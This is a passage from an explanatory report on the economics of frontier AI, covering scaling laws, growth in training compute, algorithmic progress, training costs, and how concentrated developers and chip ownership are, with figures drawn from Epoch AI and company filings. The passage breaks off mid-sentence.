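L is the loss per token on text held back from training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because several words could reasonably follow a phrase like "My favourite colour is". A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B set how large these terms are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

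| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^α | B/D^β | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher was trained on too little data. Its data term is about five times its size term, so making the model larger could have helped only a little.

Only the last two terms of the formula can shrink, and together they form the reducible part of the loss. With ten times the compute, the best choice under these exponents is to multiply N by 2.83 and D by 3.53, which together make 10. Both terms then shrink by the same factor:

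2.83^(−0.34) ≈ 3.53^(−0.28) ≈ 0.70

Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible loss by k^(−αβ/(α+β)). Here the exponent is −0.154, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, the reducible loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.17, and with a hundred times, to 0.12.

The published fit contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from one of the original paper's charts and fitted the formula again. Their exponents were about 0.35 and 0.37, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34% instead of 30%. They also found that the original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The correction strengthened the main conclusion, because the new exponents agree better with the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

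That rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model, which is lower for smaller models. Many developers therefore train on far more text than they would under the rule. Apertus was trained on about 210 tokens per parameter, and Beam on about 1,000 for each parameter active at a time.

### How lower loss turns into abilities

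Users want a model that can add, write programs or answer questions, and these abilities improve less evenly than the loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three-digit addition as an example. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right and the version with 13 billion got 8%, compared with 80% for the full model. Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, but the full model scored 60%.

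Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a single day. The loss is an average over all the text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text. A developer can therefore predict a new model's loss quite accurately without knowing what the model will be able to do, including what harm it could help people cause.

Some of the suddenness comes from how answers are scored. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) point out that a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose an answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right, a much steadier improvement. But for a user who needs the right total, the model is still useless at 43% and fairly good at 93%.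 By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in accuracy can make a large difference on long tasks. A system that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time finishes without a mistake in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so in 90%.

### The growth of training compute

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* dates the start of rapid growth in training compute to between 2010 and 2012. Before that, the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months, roughly in step with improvements in chips. Afterwards it doubled about every six months. Epoch AI has published two figures for growth since 2010, 4.4 and 4.7 times a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown slightly faster, at about 5 times a year since 2020, with a plausible range of 4 to 6 times.

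For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI splits the growth into three parts:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Better chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6 times a year, a little less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly. The figures differ because the records for many models lack one of the three numbers. Developers may also have learned to use more of their chips' capacity, but only 22 models had enough data to check this.

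Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in computing power. Chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts a very long run may lose to one who starts later with better ones. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. After that, the other two factors would increase the computing power used in training only 2.4 times a year, unless developers started adding chips faster.

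### Algorithmic progress

Developers also find ways to get the same result with less compute, as they did with the transformer in translation. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, the rate of progress is 3 times a year.

For image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, or about 1.7 times less each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared more than 200 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This means the required compute fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year, though the data were consistent with a factor anywhere from about 2 to 5.

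According to Epoch AI, the price of running a language model that reaches a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. This decline overstates progress in training methods because it also reflects cheaper chips, competition and small models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

The choice of target explains another part of the range. The figure of 44 covers only the years after AlexNet, when researchers were reducing the compute needed for an existing ability. Reaching the same accuracy with 2005 methods might have taken vastly more compute, so a measurement that included earlier years could give a much larger number.

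A third reason is that the same invention can bring larger gains to a developer with more compute. Suppose an old and a new design perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but each further tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 20% with the old design and 30% with the new one. To match the new design at 10²⁰ FLOP, the old one would need about 16 times as much compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need about 3,900 times as much.

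*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports evidence that this happened. Earlier estimates implied that language model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers tested important innovations from that period in small models, these explained a gain of less than 10 times. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10. The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs (the recurrent networks Sutskever and colleagues had used for translation) at several scales, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating this result to the scale of frontier models, they could explain a gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to transformers.

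The last step extrapolates well beyond the scales they tested, so the exact number is unreliable. The finding also conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which reported negligible changes in the scaling exponents over time. But that study compared published models, which differ in many ways at once, so it could easily have missed such a change. Direct experiments are better evidence on this point.

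The usual model of progress is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts it with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T. Suppose A is 100 and T is 10, in arbitrary units. Doubling A raises capability from 1,000 to 2,000 in the usual model. In the alternative, capability stays at 100, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms.

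If algorithmic progress depends largely on compute, a shortage of chips would slow that progress too. It could also delay discoveries, since an idea that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. However, the same paper offers another explanation for the evidence. Researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply, they might have found different improvements.

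Discoveries also vary in how much computing they take. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Some required training large models. Others, such as better ways to divide work between chips, needed many chips but little total computing. But researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more than eight H100 chips at a time.

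### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Until 2024, developers spent most of their training compute on next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had used to make GPT-3 follow instructions, was a comparatively small final stage. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering.

This training works best on problems with answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model this way without showing it any worked solutions first. During training, its score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning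 became longer.

Longer reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing down intermediate steps lets it do more computation on the problem, and it can refer back to what it has written. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write an answer of 200 tokens, and about a hundred times as much if it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

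A developer can also generate several answers and choose one. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt each. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 attempts with a separate scoring model raised it to 93%. These returns diminish too, since 64 times the computing removed only about a third of the errors.

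The new methods soon took up a larger share of training compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that reinforcement learning and other later stages made up about 15% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute. According to xAI, reinforcement learning for Grok 4 used about as much compute as the earlier stage. A developer can increase the share quickly by moving chips to reinforcement learning, but only once. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute.

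Reasoning also leaves fewer chips for training, because every user's question takes more computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that in May 2026 demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Better chips and software helped the world's capacity to run agents (systems that carry out long tasks) grow 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

### Are the returns falling?

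In one sense, the returns to computing power have always been diminishing. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss, so each step costs ten times as much as the last and lowers the loss by less. The practical question is whether systems' abilities still improve enough to justify the cost.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the usual example of disappointing returns from more compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes the Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believed that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Earlier GPT models each took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, and OpenAI did not attempt a training run that large.

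This shows that a larger model was not the best use of OpenAI's money in 2025, when reinforcement learning was new and still cheap to expand. But it is weak evidence that scaling had stopped working. GPT-4.5 may well have had the loss its developers expected, and its rival benefited from different training methods. Capabilities have also kept rising since then, as the scores of GPT-6 Astra show, although nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger models, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

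### Will data run out?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on all of this text would call for a model with 15 trillion parameters and take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times as much as Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold each year, developers would reach that amount around the start of 2028. At Apertus's higher ratio of tokens to parameters, they would run out of text with about a tenth as much compute.

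Developers can postpone running out of text by training on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes through a dataset are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but further passes soon add little. Four times the data would support about 16 times the compute. Developers can also use images, video and private documents, or have models write new training text. Generated text is most useful where a program can check it, as in reinforcement learning, and models trained carelessly on unchecked output can get worse. A shortage of text is therefore more likely to change what developers train on than to stop progress, but it may slow improvement in subjects where answers are hard to check.

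### Will power and chips run out?

The largest data centres now use about a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. So far, construction has kept up. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could train GPT-4 more than 20 times in a month, and expected a site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 such training runs a month by the end of 2027.

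*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chips as the tightest limits. Such a run would use 400 times as much computation as training Grok 4 did. If training computation grows fivefold each year, developers would reach that level in 2029.

The supply of chips may slow them down sooner. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that this can continue only while OpenAI and Anthropic can take share from other users. The two companies had 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power. If their capacity quadruples every year while the total triples,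 their share will reach about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total, and quadrupling every year would require the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027.

Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise, it expects compute to grow more slowly but progress to continue. Chips would still improve, and companies could train new models and try new methods on the hardware they already had.

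## What does a frontier system cost, and why does the cost keep most developers out?

The graphics cards used to train AlexNet cost about $1,000. About a decade later, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on hardware that cost around $800 million, according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The paper estimates that the training run itself cost only $40 million, because OpenAI could reuse the hardware. Training one more model therefore costs closer to $40 million for a company that already has chips, while a company without them needs $800 million to buy the hardware or a supplier willing to rent it.

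### The cost of a training run

Chips lose value because newer ones do more work for the same money. Cottier and colleagues calculated how much value the hardware lost during a training run, which accountants call its amortised cost. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year. The loss is fastest at the start, so for a run of a few months the formula is roughly

amortised cost = value of the hardware when training starts × 0.32 × length of the run in years

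Suppose a developer spends $300 million on 10,000 chips, or $30,000 per chip including servers and the network between them. A year later the hardware is worth $217 million. The developer then trains a model on it for 90 days, at an amortised cost of about $17 million plus electricity. For the models in the study, electricity made up 9% of the total cost on average, compared with 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for the network.

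A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting a chip. In the example, 21.6 million chip-hours at $2 an hour would cost $43 million. For real models, rental prices gave figures about twice as high as the amortised ones on average. List prices overstate what frontier developers pay, because they cover the cloud company's buildings, staff and profit, and these developers usually own their chips or negotiate private terms. When Cottier's team asked cloud companies for quotes, some were well below the published prices. The amortised figure is too low, because it leaves out the building and the people who run it.

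Few developers have published real costs to compare with these estimates. Meta reported paying about $2,500 an hour to train OPT-175B, its imitation of GPT-3, or $2.0 million in all. The rental method gives $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, probably cost about $1.2 million, between the two estimates. Cottier and colleagues think that the true cost of a model trained on Nvidia's chips could be 0.3 to 4 times their amortised estimate. For GPT-4 that means $12 million to $160 million.

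The growth rate is more certain than the cost of any one model, since an error that affects every model equally cancels out. Among 41 models that each ranked in the top ten for training compute at release, the amortised cost grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Calculating the cost from rental prices instead gave 2.5 times a year. Google has never sold its TPU chips, so the cost of models trained on them depends on a guess at the chips' value. Excluding those models gave growth of about 3 times a year. Costs rose more slowly than training compute because a dollar bought more computing each year.

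Cottier and colleagues extended this trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of 2027:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Grok 4 provides a rough check on the trend. Its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training would take about 470 million chip-hours on H100s running at 30% of their peak speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost $940 million, or perhaps half as much if amortised. The trend gives about $310 million for July 2025, when xAI released the model. The errors are large enough that the amortised estimate and the trend are compatible, and the projected date for the first training run with an amortised cost of $1 billion still looks plausible.

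### Experiments, failed runs and staff

Before the final training run, which produces the released model, a developer runs many smaller experiments, some of which fail, and may train models that it never releases. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final run alone, most likely about 2.2 times. On that basis, hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 cost about $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3.

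They also estimated what the developers paid their researchers and engineers to build GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29 to 49% of the total development cost, or 19 to 33% without the company shares that employees receive as part of their pay. With those shares included, hardware made up 47 to 64% and energy 2 to 6%. These figures cover models from 2020 to 2023. The staff estimates are rough. The team counted the people credited on each model, assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on it, and used a median yearly pay of $330,000.

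Newer evidence covers the computing budgets of whole companies. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of this spending went into the models the companies released and compares the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

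| Developer | Period | Research and development computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs comes from a single video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. But final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies. OpenAI's total was about ten times the cost of its final runs. This is much higher than the factor of 2.2 for a single model because a company's budget also covers basic research and models that are never released.

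By the same estimate, all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $500 million together. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted in April of that year that developers would soon spend close to $1 billion on a single run, but OpenAI had not reached that level by the end of the year.

The cost of one training run has also become a poor guide to the cost of staying at the frontier. GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, yet OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Low reported costs for a single model, such as DeepSeek's figure for DeepSeek-V3, often cover only the final run.

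### Whole company budgets

A developer also has to pay for inference. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, for both research and serving users. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The newsletter relies on reporting by Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified, but OpenAI has not published the accounts.

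Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the company's computing bill as follows. Anthropic disclosed the figures in the first three rows, and the last two are estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
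| All computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Two thirds of the company's computing bill in 2026 went to training, research and internal use of its models, and only about a quarter went to serving paying customers.

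Most of the data centres belong to their largest owners, known as hyperscalers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 on long-lasting assets, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. That was 77% more than in 2025, according to Financial Times figures cited in the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Epoch AI expects the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Adding the developers' budgets to this total would count some money twice, because when OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, its payments help cover what Microsoft spent on them.

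### How high costs lead to few developers

Whether costs limit a market to a few companies depends on how much each company must spend before it has anything to sell, and on whether that sum grows with the number of customers. Restaurants as a whole cost far more to run than AI developers do, but a new restaurant can open with only a small fraction of that money.

Training is a fixed cost, so it is the same for one customer as for ten million. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion training a model. One has 10 million customers and the other has 100,000, so training costs the first $100 per customer and the second $10,000. If serving each customer costs another $50, the larger developer can charge $170 and make a profit of $200 million. The smaller one would have to charge $10,050 to break even.

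Vipra and Korinek (2023) analyse this problem in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. They argue that a general-purpose model spreads its fixed cost over many uses. The same model can plan a holiday and look for errors in a program, so its developer can enter a new market without paying for training again. They also consider whether more users make a model better by providing training data, but judge this effect small compared with the saving from spreading the cost.

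Anthropic's accounts fit the argument. In the first half of 2025, it spent slightly more on training, research and internal use than it earned in revenue. A year later it spent about five times as much on them, but that was only 36% of its revenue. The cost of serving customers fell from 88% of revenue to 15%. Part of that fall may not last, because Anthropic had too few chips to meet demand.

The smaller developer in the example could instead train a cheaper model. If it spends $10 million, that is $100 for each of its 100,000 customers, the same as its rival spends per customer. It is at a disadvantage only when it tries to match the best system. For this reason, Vipra and Korinek expected a few companies to make the most capable models and many to compete behind them.

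Besides money, developers need chips and experienced staff, and both are scarce. Developers reserve computing power far in advance. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its prospectus lists contracts that run as late as 2036. These include $161.2 billion to rent TPUs from the chip company Broadcom and at least $110 billion for Amazon's cloud. A table by Tom's Hardware lists nine contracts, six of which Anthropic can leave only in narrow circumstances, such as a supplier's failure to deliver. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that a later filing puts the company's total commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About half of this is due by the end of 2030, and some payments continue until 2045.

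Suppliers have good reasons to prefer customers who can make such promises. A newcomer without a long record of revenue has to buy what is left, often for a short period and at a higher price. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Even Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it competes for computing with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources", as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. More chip factories would help, but most capacity for making the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, and factories elsewhere will take years to change that.

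Experienced staff are also scarce. Vipra and Korinek point out that it takes years to learn how to build a frontier model and that companies now keep many of their methods secret. A new developer therefore has to hire people who already work for the leaders and pay them enough to join a company that is behind. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, it offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them as much computing as any rival had, and few other companies could have offered either.

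Larger companies can also survive a failed training run more easily. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". A company with several other runs under way loses some money and time when one fails, but a company that has spent everything on a single run may have to close.

Finally, revenue from a successful model pays for the next one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion. If so, revenue had already covered most of its past costs. Revenue also makes it easier to borrow, sell shares and sign long contracts. But Anthropic has now committed to spend so much that it has to keep growing. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. To help finance this, it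 planned to raise about $85 billion after fees from its first public sale of shares and a private sale to business partners.

### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the usual example, since a second set under the same street would double the cost without bringing anybody more water. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly. If two developers each spend $1 billion on nearly identical models, a single developer could do the same work for half the money. However, it could charge more than the service costs to provide, because its customers would have no other supplier.

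So far the market has not developed that way. When Vipra and Korinek wrote, OpenAI was the clear leader. Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023, but $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. OpenAI's early lead in customers did not stop a much smaller company from joining it at the frontier, and Google and others also build competing systems. This shows that a lead can be overcome, but not that entry is easy, because Anthropic began in 2021, when a frontier model cost a few million dollars to train, and few companies can raise $141 billion.

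Falling prices, another common argument against the monopoly theory, are weak evidence of competition if the developer's costs fell by about as much, because a monopolist may also lower its prices when its costs fall. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. It also says that it kept its profit margins, so its own costs may have fallen by about as much as its prices.

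Profits are better evidence of how much competition Anthropic faces. In the first half of 2026 it kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, which on its own might suggest a monopoly, but it spent most of that money on research, marketing and fees to the companies that resell its models. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, or about 3%. A company without serious rivals could spend less on research and keep the difference. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends on continuing to develop the most capable models, which suggests that it has to keep spending on research.

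A frontier developer has to keep training new models because existing ones lose their value quickly. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, although the advantage from customers' switching costs lasts longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Unlike a water company, which can use its pipes for decades, a developer that stopped training new models would soon be selling something that others offer cheaply or give away.

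Short-lived models make it hard for one company to keep a monopoly, but they also make it more expensive to compete. If the $1 billion model in the earlier example stays competitive for a year, it costs the larger developer $100 per customer per year and the smaller one $10,000. If it lasts only six months, each developer has to train two models a year, and those costs double to $200 and $20,000.

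The shortage of chips also makes a monopoly less likely. The theory assumes that the leader can serve every extra customer at a low cost, but Anthropic has regularly had more demand than computing power. When it runs out of reserved capacity, it has to rent chips at short notice, usually at a higher price. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the third-quarter loss to these rentals. Customers whom one developer can't serve will go to another, but only while chips are scarce.

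The evidence better fits a natural oligopoly, a market with room for only a few companies. Suppose users of frontier systems together pay $120 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $30 billion a year on research and training to keep up. The market can then support at most four developers. If only the cost of keeping up doubles, to $60 billion, there is room for two. If the surplus from users doubles as well, there is room for four again. The number of developers therefore depends on whether the cost of keeping up grows faster than that surplus.

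Money from outside the AI market can keep more developers at the frontier than their customers alone would support. Google and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising profits, and investors have financed other companies for years in the hope of later profits. But this money is limited, and Epoch AI reports that capital spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits.

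## How concentrated is the development of frontier AI?

How concentrated frontier AI development appears depends a good deal on whether one counts the models made, the chips owned or the chips used. Universities now make very few large models, and five companies own most of the world's AI chips. But those five rent out many of their chips, and even the developer that uses the most probably uses no more than about 15% of the total.

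### Companies and universities

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from the university's AI institute, counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies alone made 87, universities alone made one, and companies and universities together made five. The other two came from other kinds of organisation. OpenAI had the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

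The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff include a model if it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or attracted many citations. They choose the models by hand and are still adding ones from past years, so the list is incomplete. Each model counts as one entry, so a company that releases many small models gets more entries than one that releases a few large ones. OpenAI's 19 models and Anthropic's seven therefore do not show that OpenAI did nearly three times as much frontier work.

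Training compute is a better guide to who can build large systems. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) studied 650 notable models and called a model large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for models of its time. University laboratories made about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers made around 81% in 2022.

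The gap was widest for models that learn from unlabelled data, such as language models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest such model from a university-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. Even with supercomputers at an American national laboratory, the team had less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest company model.

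Most company researchers do not work at that scale either. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. On average, teams with industry members used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams. But only about 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, so a minority of industry teams accounts for much of the difference.

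The 81% figure shows how much of the work companies do, but not how many companies do it. It would be the same whether one company had made all those models or fifty had made a few each. The top quarter also includes many models far below the frontier.

Universities have adapted partly by studying models that companies release. The number of NeurIPS papers about Google's BERT and closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Academics avoid the cost of training these models, but companies decide which ones they can examine.

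### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI compares companies' computing capacity by converting different chips into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured by how many low-precision operations a chip can do per second at peak. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for differences in memory and software, so Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, which depends mainly on raw speed.

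Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those H100-equivalents.

Companies rarely say how many chips they buy, so these figures have to be estimated. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that share among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. Mistakes are easy to make, and in April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice, which made the world total about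 5% too high. Correcting the error is enough to lower the hyperscalers' share from 71% to about 68%, which may be why Epoch AI has also given it as about two thirds.

### Who uses them?

Owning chips is different from using them to develop frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, while Google rents out a large part of what it owns and Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. The site has computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI reports that this site and part of a second one will cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year.

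The best evidence on chip use is OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts for its capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows how to convert this into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 chips do more work per watt, so the same power could do the work of 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI has a mixture of old and new chips, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing is 1.6 million.

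The world total is harder to pin down. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but data centres need time to install them. If that takes three months, about 16 million were running, and OpenAI's share was

1.7 million / 16 million ≈ 11%

If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and OpenAI's share was 14%. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 15% to cover both cases.

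Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for five American developers. The last column below compares these estimates with a world total of 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
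| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the five use about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the world total. If the world total were 12 million, their share would be 51%, so the common claim that they use less than half of the world's AI chips depends on how fast data centres install new ones. The shorter delay is more likely. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that it took only weeks. But Nvidia sometimes records a sale before the cloud company has received the chips, which adds to the delay.

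The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because neither company says how it divides its chips between frontier AI and its other businesses. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also cover different things. Cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers. Epoch AI includes that capacity in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it, but tries to exclude it from OpenAI's, which it could increase by as much as 25%.

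Much of the remaining capacity goes to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend videos. The remainder also includes Chinese developers, because Epoch AI has not yet estimated their use.

### Is the share of the largest developers growing?

If OpenAI and Anthropic both quadrupled their capacity every year while the world total tripled, their combined share would grow by a factor of 4/3 each year. The time it takes to double is then

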